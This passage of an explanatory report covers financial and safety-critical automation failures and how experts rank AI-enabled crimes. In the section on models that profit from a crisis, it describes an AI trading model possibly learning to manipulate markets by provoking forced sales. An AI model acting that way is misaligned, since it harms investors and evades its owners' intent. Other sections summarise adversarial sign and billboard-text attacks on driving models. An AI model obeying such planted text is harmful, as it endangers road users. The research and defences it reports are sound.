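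CME Group (2010) defended the fund company, pointing out that its sale was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini trading. That percentage isn't very informative, because the price depended on how many buyers were left that afternoon. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the US futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit" and that buyers were already getting scarce when the sale began.

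Knight Capital's trading accident on 1 August 2012 did lasting damage, but only to one firm. A fault stopped its order-routing software from registering filled orders, so the software kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares and built up unwanted holdings of about 3.5 billion dollars in 80 stocks, according to Courthouse News. It lost more than 460 million dollars getting rid of its unwanted positions. The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and fined it 12 million dollars.

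Knight came close to bankruptcy, but investors were able to rescue it within days because its loss was clear almost at once and small by Wall Street standards. The loss was permanent, unlike the enormous but brief fall in prices during the flash crash. A financial crisis requires losses that are both large and lasting, and these most often result from borrowing.

### Borrowed money and forced sales

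Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100, of which 10 is its own money and 90 is borrowed. Its *leverage*, the ratio of its assets to its own money, is ten. If prices fall by 2 percent, the assets are worth 98. The fund still owes 90, so its own money has shrunk to 8. To get back to a leverage of ten, it can hold only 80 in assets, so it must sell 18. A fund with no debt would have lost the same 2 and could have waited for prices to recover.

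The fund's sale pushes prices down again. The table compares a market with one such fund to a market with three, on the assumption that every 18 of sales lowers prices by 1 percent.

| Round | One fund: fall in price | It sells | Three funds: fall in price | Each sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18 | 2% | 18 |
| 2 | 1% | 7.2 | 3% | 21.6 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.6 | 3.6% | 18.1 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 3.0% | 9.8 |

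With one fund, the spiral dies out and prices fall by about 3.5 percent in total. With three, prices fall by about 11 percent in four rounds, and each fund has only 2.5 of its original 10 left. None of the three has taken more risk than the single fund did, but they happen to own the same assets.

Two further effects can make the spiral worse. First, buyers may withdraw, which the table does not account for. In 2010 almost all of them did so within minutes, and each sale then moved the price much further. Second, lenders may get nervous and reduce the leverage they allow. If they cut it from ten to eight after the first fall, the fund must sell 34 instead of 18. If prices drop by more than 10 percent before the fund can sell anything, the fund loses all its own money and the bank that lent to it takes the rest of the loss.

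British pension funds went through such a spiral in September 2022, without any AI involvement. Many had used borrowed money to increase their holdings of government bonds (gilts). When an unpopular budget sent gilt prices down, the funds had to sell gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts to stop the spiral.

The conditions for another spiral exist. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says that hedge funds have substantially increased their borrowing to buy shares. It also warns that in many countries' government bond markets, a small number of hedge funds make similar trades with a lot of borrowed money. After war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, hedge funds amplified the swings in gilt prices as they reduced their debts. The market coped, partly because of reforms since 2022.

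### Would AI traders all sell together?

*Herding* means that many traders make the same trade at the same time, whether or not they copy one another. It turns the events in the first half of the table into those in the second half. Economists disagree about whether AI will cause more herding.

Some expect AI to steady markets because software doesn't panic. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on investment decisions with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less often than people do, so wider use of AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit could make them follow the crowd. This is a serious qualification because a trading firm is likely to give its agents that instruction.

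Hansen and Lee studied herding in the narrower sense of ignoring what you know to follow others. AI traders that never look at each other can still act alike if they reason alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. For each model they set aside the part of its trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and examined the remainder, which is where shared mistakes would show up. If the remainder has variance σ² for each model, and any two models' remainders have a correlation of ρ (rho), then the average across *N* models has variance

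(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more models join the market, because their independent quirks cancel out, but the second doesn't depend on *N*. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance. More capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no significant difference. Seven models is a small sample for a trend, but the result suggests that buying AI from different suppliers may not protect a market much.

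AI traders that act alike can also make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which the AI traders knew the asset's true value, and the more of them there were, the closer the price stayed to that value. They then gave every trader a stream of commentary claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, pricing errors grew to between five and seven times the baseline. The test partly measured obedience, because the commentary also told the traders to use the lower figure, and no real rumour is so unanimous. Still, it seems right that AI traders will make prices more accurate when their shared information is good and less accurate when it is bad.

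The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives two more reasons for optimism. Better analysis could stop indebted funds from being surprised by price moves, and AI could help investment managers tailor portfolios to each client, so that fewer investors hold the same assets. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has suggested that both sides may be right, because a market full of AI traders could price information better in normal times and still be less resilient to a shock.

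### False news

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US shares lost 136 billion dollars within minutes because automated systems acted on one unverified headline (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). The agency denied the story, and prices recovered almost as fast. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3 percent and soon recovered.

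Wang and Saxena tested how AI traders would respond to such hoaxes by showing three language models the 2013 message, with "the President" in place of Obama's name. DeepSeek's model sold in 99 percent of cases and Google's in 96 percent. OpenAI's almost always held, and its usual stated reason was that the report needed confirmation. With Obama's name restored, Google's model sold in only 28 percent of cases, mostly because it recognised the message as a famous hoax. A model's response to an old hoax is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a new one.

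The researchers then simulated the market for one thinly traded share, with agents that each owned 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. They released a fake report of bad news about the company. With 100 agents based on the DeepSeek model, the price fell by at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs. It fell that far in 92 percent of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300 agents. In a typical run with 400 agents, the price fell from 100 dollars to about 91 and recovered within minutes.

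When 400 agents each made decisions at their own interval of one to ten minutes, instead of on a shared clock, the proportion of runs with a crash fell from 100 to 13 percent. With 600 agents, it was still 97 percent. Real agents don't share a clock, so 13 percent is the more realistic figure for 400 agents. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash reliably. That is about 1 percent of the AI-run accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those 1,500 would all have to own the same share and use the same model.

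This simulation is good evidence that a hoax could set off a flash crash in a small company's shares. It provides little evidence about a lasting crisis, because the simulated agents have no debts and other traders always buy when the price falls below the true value.

A false rumour that a bank is failing is more dangerous than one about a fire at the White House. Reporters can quickly check for a fire, but a bank can't easily prove that it will have enough cash tomorrow. Suppose a sound bank has deposits of 100 and holds 10 in cash, with the rest of its assets in loans that would take months to sell at full price. If the rumour leads customers to withdraw 30, the bank must raise the other 20 by selling loans at a discount, and the losses may make the rumour true. Even a customer who doesn't believe the rumour has a reason to withdraw before others do.

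Bank runs are also faster than they used to be. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew 42 billion dollars in one day after alarm spread through messages and social media. AI played no known part in the run. The alarm was largely justified, since the bank had big losses on its bonds. Customers also had an unusually strong reason to leave because more than 90 percent of the bank's deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance.

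In February 2025 the British research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper tested how AI-written rumours might start a bank run. They showed fabricated posts about a bank to 500 people in the UK, and about 60 percent said they would be at least somewhat likely to move their money. The groups estimated that spending £10 on advertising such posts could shift up to £1 million in deposits. That estimate is unreliable, because people often don't do what they tell a survey they would, and insurance covers most households' savings in full. The risk is more serious for a bank that is already weak and has many large business accounts.

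### Attacks on payment systems

A cyberattack can make a healthy firm miss its payments. If bank A can't send the 5 billion dollars it owes bank B this afternoon, B may be unable to pay C, even though all three have plenty of assets. In November 2023, ransomware disabled ICBC's US brokerage, which settled trades in US government bonds. The brokerage temporarily owed 9 billion dollars to its settlement bank, BNY Mellon, and its parent, China's largest bank, had to put in money. Markets absorbed the disruption because only one firm was down and its parent had enough money to support it.

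In October 2023, Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which hackers disrupt a major payment system. They estimated that the world economy would lose 3.5 trillion dollars over five years, within a range of 2.2 trillion to 16 trillion depending on severity. The central figure is 35 times the MIT survey's threshold for a catastrophe, but only about 0.6 percent of what the world produces in five years, so a fairly small error in the assumed knock-on effects would change it a lot. Nobody has seen a payment system fail on that scale, so the estimate is best read as an illustration of how much the world economy depends on payments.

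The Bank of England's July report describes three ways in which AI's new skill at hacking could affect finance. In the mildest, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, and the main burden is constant patching, which causes some outages. In the second, large banks defend themselves well but smaller suppliers shared by many of them do not, so a break-in at one supplier disrupts several banks. In the worst, unfixed flaws accumulate and attackers exploit the same ones at many firms at once, disrupting payments, trading and the settlement of trades. The Bank doesn't attach probabilities to these outcomes.

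A payment attack would do the most harm when markets are falling, because indebted funds then need to send cash to their lenders within hours. If a payment didn't arrive, the lender couldn't tell whether it was stuck or the fund had run out of money.

The length of a disruption matters as much as its breadth. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during an attack, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do since 2022 (Breeden, 2026). Breeden also raised the idea of requiring important firms to keep completely separate backup systems or to be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

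### Models that profit from a crisis

In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that an AI trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. For example, a model that has bet on falling prices might learn that selling heavily when trading is quiet triggers forced sales by other funds. Its owners might neither intend nor notice this.

The idea is plausible because simple algorithms have learned to manipulate prices in simulations without being told to. But those algorithms needed an enormous number of trials, and real crises are rare, so a model would more likely learn the tactic from small disturbances or in a simulated market. The tactic might then fail in a real one. A language model could also get the idea from the many books about traders who profited from crashes. Nobody has reported a case of either.

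So far, professional firms seem to give AI little freedom to trade. In an April letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) stated that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would endanger the system. The July report found that trading firms used AI agents mostly for research, coding and other lower-risk work. It predicts that this will change if agents start to beat older models in tests. Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 accounts suggests that amateurs are moving faster to let AI trade, though with much less money each.

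The Bank is trying to study the problem before it arises. With the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, it is building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the June announcement of the work, describes plans to compare these models with managers that follow fixed rules and to look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The Bank is also adding AI to the scenarios in its stress tests, which assess whether firms could survive a given shock.

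### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A *circuit breaker* stops trading automatically when prices move too far. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, and again if it falls 13 percent, except near the close. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The pause gives people time to check the news, find cash and notice bargains. The 7 percent limit stopped US trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

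Individual shares have their own limits, which regulators introduced after the flash crash. A large company's share price can't move more than 5 percent from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds. Wang and Saxena added this rule to their simulation and ran the fake headline 300 times, with 200 or 400 agents. Trading never paused, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the gap never got big enough.

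A *kill switch* instead cuts off particular traders or programs. European rules already require algorithmic trading firms to have one for their own orders. In the June speech, Breeden asked whether markets might need a similar switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, and the Bank has not proposed a design.

Wang and Saxena's results support a switch close to the trader. They had brokers freeze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the AI model. With 400 agents, this reduced the average fall after the fake headline from about 9.6 percent to 1.1 percent. The freeze also produced some false alarms. Agents based on Google's model, which traded the most in quiet conditions, triggered it an average of 2.4 times per hour in calm markets.

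A badly designed switch can cause the damage it is meant to prevent. When the researchers made agents sell everything after a 3 percent loss, instead of just stopping, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit, just as falling prices push indebted funds past theirs.

Even a switch that only stops trading is risky, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities abandoned it. Many observers blamed the closures on traders rushing to sell, although Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons.

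Debts also keep falling due during a halt. A fund that can't sell shares to repay a lender may sell bonds instead, which spreads the trouble to a market that was working. If AI agents are doing much of the buying, switching them all off removes buyers as well as sellers. In Wang and Saxena's tests, for example, Google's model often bought after prices fell. An intruder who gained control of a market-wide switch could also close the market at will.

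Cutting off only the faulty agents would avoid most of these problems, but someone would have to identify them in time. The worst of the flash crash was over in less than half an hour, and Knight Capital needed 45 minutes to stop its own software.

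## Failures of safety-critical automation

An aircraft can't be stopped in mid-air while people find out what went wrong, the way an exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes. Software that flies planes, steers cars or watches for missiles must either keep working or leave people enough time to take over. Most of the failures below involved no attacker, and several involved no AI, but they matter for AI because companies are giving it the same kinds of jobs.

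### From sensor to human takeover

When a driverless car approaches a stop sign, a camera records the scene, software identifies the sign, and the car brakes. If the software reads the sign as a speed limit, good brakes don't help. A person may be able to take control, but only if they notice the mistake in time.

| Link | What should happen | A case in which it failed | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
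| Sensor | An instrument measures the surroundings | Boeing 737 MAX: a sensor reported a false angle | No |
| Interpretation | Software works out what the measurement means | Altered signs: a vision system read "stop" as a speed limit | Yes |
| Action | The machine responds within safe limits | Boeing 737 MAX: software pushed the nose down repeatedly | No |
| Human takeover | A person notices the error and corrects it | Uber test car: the operator was distracted by her phone | Partly, in the software she was supervising |

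The first three links also form a loop, because each movement of the car changes what its camera captures next. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, notes that errors can cascade through this loop and that researchers have rarely tested for such cascades.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilots' command. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used data from only one of them.

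In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut the power to that part of the controls. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same kind of failure killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. This account comes from the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

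A bad sensor explains why MCAS gave the first wrong command, but not why it gave 20 more. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), lists the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the tail as separate safety issues. Limiting the commands might have saved both planes despite the false readings.

Boeing expected pilots to deal with any malfunction, although most of them didn't know that MCAS existed. In 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines are based on a response within four seconds. An alert meant to warn crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

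MCAS was conventional software, and Bellamy (2019) reports that it took values from a lookup table. Engineers could therefore read exactly what it would do, which is rarely possible with a neural network. But this helped only if someone asked what would happen after a sensor failed. Other parties shared the fault with Boeing. Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash.

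### Altered road signs

At the Arizona workshop, Eric Horvitz gave the example of a car that misreads a "stop" sign as "yield". TechCentral doesn't name the research, but it was probably *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). The paper showed an altered image of a stop sign that a neural network labelled as a yield sign. The image still looked like an ordinary stop sign to a person.

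Papernot and colleagues also showed that an attacker doesn't need to see inside the network. They sent images to an online recognition service, trained a substitute on its answers and found small image changes that fooled the substitute. The same changes fooled the original 84 percent of the time. But their stop sign was a digital image, and a car has to recognize a metal one from different distances and angles.

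Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues addressed that problem a few months after the workshop, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They put black and white stickers that resembled graffiti on a real stop sign. A neural network misread the sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. However, the researchers had built the network themselves and designed the stickers with full knowledge of it.

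Production cars have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published methods of hiding signs on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method worked (6.7 percent), compared with an average success rate of 51.6 percent in the original papers. Both hid stop signs from the same car, and both worked in all three trials. The cars moved at 5 miles an hour in bright sunshine. The researchers counted a success when the car failed to display the sign to its driver, so the tests don't show whether any car would have failed to stop at a junction. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports consistent success against one commercial system on the road.

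Three of the four car models remembered a sign until they had passed it, so an attack that hides a sign from them must work every time they could detect it. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign, and the attack has an 85 percent chance of hiding it each time. If these chances are independent, the attack works all ten times with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent. A fake sign needs to work only once. If it has a 10 percent chance each time, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Memory therefore makes real signs harder to hide but fake ones more dangerous. It can't fully explain the attacks' low success rate, because the only car they fooled had this memory, and every attack failed on the car without it.

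Newer systems may be misled by ordinary words in a scene, without anyone having to compute a special pattern. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a model that takes in images and text and produces driving commands. Told to drive ahead in an edited street scene, the model turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT". In another scene, it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The tests used a laboratory set-up, not a production car.

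A vandal with stickers has to visit every junction, which keeps the harm local.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It was travelling at 45 miles an hour, so she was roughly 110 metres away. Hard braking on a dry road would have stopped the car in about 30 metres.

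The sensors worked, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. It changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019) reported that the system's design took no account of people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time the software recognised that a collision was imminent, only emergency braking could have helped. Uber had designed the system to leave that to the operator, who was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

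Machine learning contributed to the failure to recognise the pedestrian, but people had decided to rule out automatic emergency braking and rely on one operator. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The second finding is more useful for prevention, because almost anyone will lose concentration after hours of watching a car drive itself. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

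### One fault in every copy

A software fault is present in every car that runs the software, whereas an operator who looks at her phone endangers only the people near one car. A backup that runs the same software can fail for the same reason.

Suppose a machine has two braking channels, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables several supposedly independent systems together. To allow for it, engineers estimate the share of each channel's failures that have a shared cause, and call that share β (beta, unrelated to the worm's rate of spread). If *p* is the chance that one channel fails, the chance that both fail is

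βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With *p* at 0.001 and β at 5 percent, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 0.9 in a million. A double failure is therefore about 50 times as likely as in the simple calculation. A third channel hardly helps if the shared cause disables it too, because the 50 in a million remains. Cutting β from 5 to 1 percent would make a double failure about a fifth as likely.

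Redundant sensors can fail together from the same cause. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus froze in similar positions. The flight computers rejected the third, which was correct, and pushed the nose down. The plane lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

A programming error that makes one system fail will almost always make a backup running identical software fail too, so β for these errors is near 100 percent. Having separate teams write different programs for the same job helps, but less than it would if the programs failed independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that students had written independently. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

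Shared faults also change the pattern of accidents across a fleet, even when the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose 100,000 cars each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, there is about one a day, which ambulances and hospitals can handle. If they all come from a single shared fault, all 100,000 cars fail on the same day, on average about once every 270 years.

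The largest real example came on the morning of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules for its software, which watches corporate computers for intruders. The rules referred to a 21st piece of data, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. The automatic check that should have caught the mismatch had a bug. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1 percent of those running Windows.

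CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. A spare server was no use if it ran the same security software. The cause was a conventional programming error, as at Knight Capital, and involved no attacker or AI model.

Backup systems can cause failures. Amazon's cloud service ran several independent copies of a program that maintains its internet addresses, so that the others could continue if one stopped. In October 2025, two copies fell out of sync and deleted every address for an important database service in one region. Websites and apps around the world stopped working, and engineers had to restore the addresses manually.

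### Driverless fleets in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has had several faults that appeared in more than one car. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) after some drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

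On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. California barred the company from its freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also notes that the construction-site incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused freeway driving in all its US markets. This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

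Later in November Waymo issued two more recalls, one for how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and one for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the number as 3,871 and adds that Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes.

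Shared software lets a company fix a fault in every car at once, but only if the fix works. Waymo told regulators that by 17 November 2025 it had fully deployed an update to keep its cars from driving past stopped school buses. Most of the incidents known to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. These later incidents show that the update didn't solve the problem, but not that the cars got worse, because the fleet was growing and people were watching for such incidents.

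Human takeover can also fail across a whole fleet, because a remote team large enough for an ordinary day is too small when every car needs help for the same reason at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated dark signals as four-way stops at thousands of junctions, but sometimes they first requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood still in the road.

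All these failures caused little harm, and the size of the fleet limits how bad they could get. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars killed one person on the same day, the deaths would be about 90 times the 50-death threshold in California's AI law but less than half a percent of the million deaths in the MIT survey. Millions of cars with the same software could do far more damage, but it is hard to imagine a fault that would make most of them kill someone before anybody could stop them.

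### False nuclear alarms

A single misinterpreted signal could cause a million deaths if it started a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

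The system used conventional software, and the human check worked. It is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war, because others would have had to accept the warning and Soviet leaders would have had to order an attack. US systems have also given false alarms. In November 1979 a training exercise appeared on warning screens as a real attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false missile warnings. Both times officers checked other sensors, which showed no attack because the fault did not affect them.

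The rarity of real attacks is another reason to doubt an alarm. If a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years and a real attack once in 1,000 years, about 99 percent of alarms are false, even if the system never misses an attack. AI might distinguish clouds from missiles better than the Soviet software did, but developers cannot train it on recordings of real nuclear attacks, and an unusual input could mislead it in ways that nobody had tested for.

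The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but most nuclear-armed states did not support it. As of December 2026 no treaty requires human control or provides for inspections to check it.

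The promises also cover only the decision to launch, so militaries may still use AI to interpret warnings and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide could formally remain in control while relying entirely on software to know what was happening. Petrov could dismiss his computer's warning because he had his own reason to doubt it and radar hadn't confirmed the attack.

### What automation prevents

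These cases give a distorted picture of automation, because nobody investigates the accidents that it prevents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group, found that automatic emergency braking cuts crashes into the rear of another vehicle by about half. Commercial flying became much safer during the decades when computers took over more of it.

Driverless cars also compare well with human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, examined 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a person at the wheel. They found that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads. Waymo has an interest in the result, but US companies must report such crashes to the regulator, which makes it harder to count them selectively.

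Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. About 1.26 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance in the study. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below the human one. That figure assumes the software stays the same, but Waymo updates it often.

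These averages cannot rule out a rare fault that hits every car at once, but the everyday benefit of automation is large enough to outweigh much of that risk. Around 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If automation eventually prevented half of those deaths, it would save 20,000 lives a year, whereas a 1 percent annual chance of a shared fault that killed 10,000 people would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. The case for automating nuclear warning systems is much weaker, since there is no comparable toll of everyday accidents to reduce.

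### Certification and staged release

*Certification* means that a regulator examines a design before the public uses it. The company must list what could go wrong and give evidence that each failure is very unlikely or survivable. The 737 MAX passed certification in March 2017.

One reason was that the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they felt "undue pressure", according to the House committee's report. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, and an international review found that the company had not presented the program to the FAA as a complete function (Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019)). Bellamy adds that Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during flight testing, and that the evaluation of worst-case sensor failures was inadequate.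 Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the FAA required MCAS to use data from both sensors before the plane could return to service.

Certification suits designs that rarely change and whose failures engineers can list, but a driverless car's software changes often, and nobody can list everything a neural network might misread. US regulators generally don't approve new car designs in advance. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect appears. After the death in Tempe, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies that want to test driverless cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment.

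In a *staged release*, a company gives new software to a few users first and watches for trouble. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to every customer at once. The fault appeared immediately, so if the company had started with 1 percent of customers, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases.

Rare faults can easily pass through the first stage of a phased rollout. If a fault shows up once in 10 million miles on average, a trial of one million miles has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and then introduces them to public roads in phases, but still had to stop its freeway service twice in California in 2026. A trial in one city is unlikely to include a city-wide power cut. An attacker who knows of a fault can also wait until the software is widely used before exploiting it.

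## How experts rank the scenarios

No government can prepare equally well for escaped malware, a market crash and a fault in every driverless car, so someone has to rank them. The ranking depends on how likely each event is, how much harm it would do, how easily an attacker could cause it and how hard it would be to prevent. People who agree on all four can still rank the events differently.

Ministers comparing a nationwide blackout with a wave of tailored scam emails would rank the blackout first if they cared most about the worst harm, and the emails first if they cared most about what will probably happen this year. If they wanted to know where the next million pounds would do most good, they might choose a third danger that is less harmful than a blackout but cheap to prevent.

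### The 2020 ranking of AI crimes

In February 2019 University College London held a two-day workshop on crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, published the resulting ranking. Of the 31 participants, 14 were academics, 10 came from the police, defence and other public bodies, and 7 came from private companies. They worked in small mixed groups and judged each crime on four criteria:

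- harm to victims or society
- profit to the criminal, including non-financial aims such as spreading terror
- achievability, meaning how feasible the crime would be
- difficulty of defeat, meaning how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable

For each criterion, a group had a board of 16 squares arranged in columns of one, two, three, four, three, two and one. Participants wrote each crime on a sticky note and moved the notes until the least worrying were on the left and the most worrying on the right. This is a simple form of *q-sorting*, which makes people pick out the extremes and saves them from arguing about the middle. The scores are only relative, because 16 trivial crimes would fill the board in the same pattern as 16 terrible ones.

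The researchers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged similar crimes until 18 remained, and averaged and standardised the groups' scores. They then gave each crime an overall score:

min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The left sum represents the crime's chance of success, and the right sum represents its effect. The formula takes the smaller of the two, so a crime ranks high only if it is likely to succeed and would have a large effect. The scores below are invented, but they show how much the ranking depends on taking the smaller sum.

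| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat | Smaller of the two sums | All four added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing a market | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Tailored scam emails | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The emails rank higher under the workshop's formula, but the market crash ranks higher if the four scores are added together or if only harm is counted.

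Fake audio and video of real people ranked first. The other five crimes in the highest group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing (deceptive messages written for each victim), disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI.

Learning-based cyberattacks, in which AI probes many systems at once and tailors its attack to each, ranked in the middle group. Participants thought them harmful and profitable but were less sure that criminals could carry them out. The same group included "market bombing", which is trading to damage a competitor, a currency or the whole financial system. Participants rated its harm and profit high but its achievability low, because markets are extremely hard to simulate and trading on that scale is expensive.

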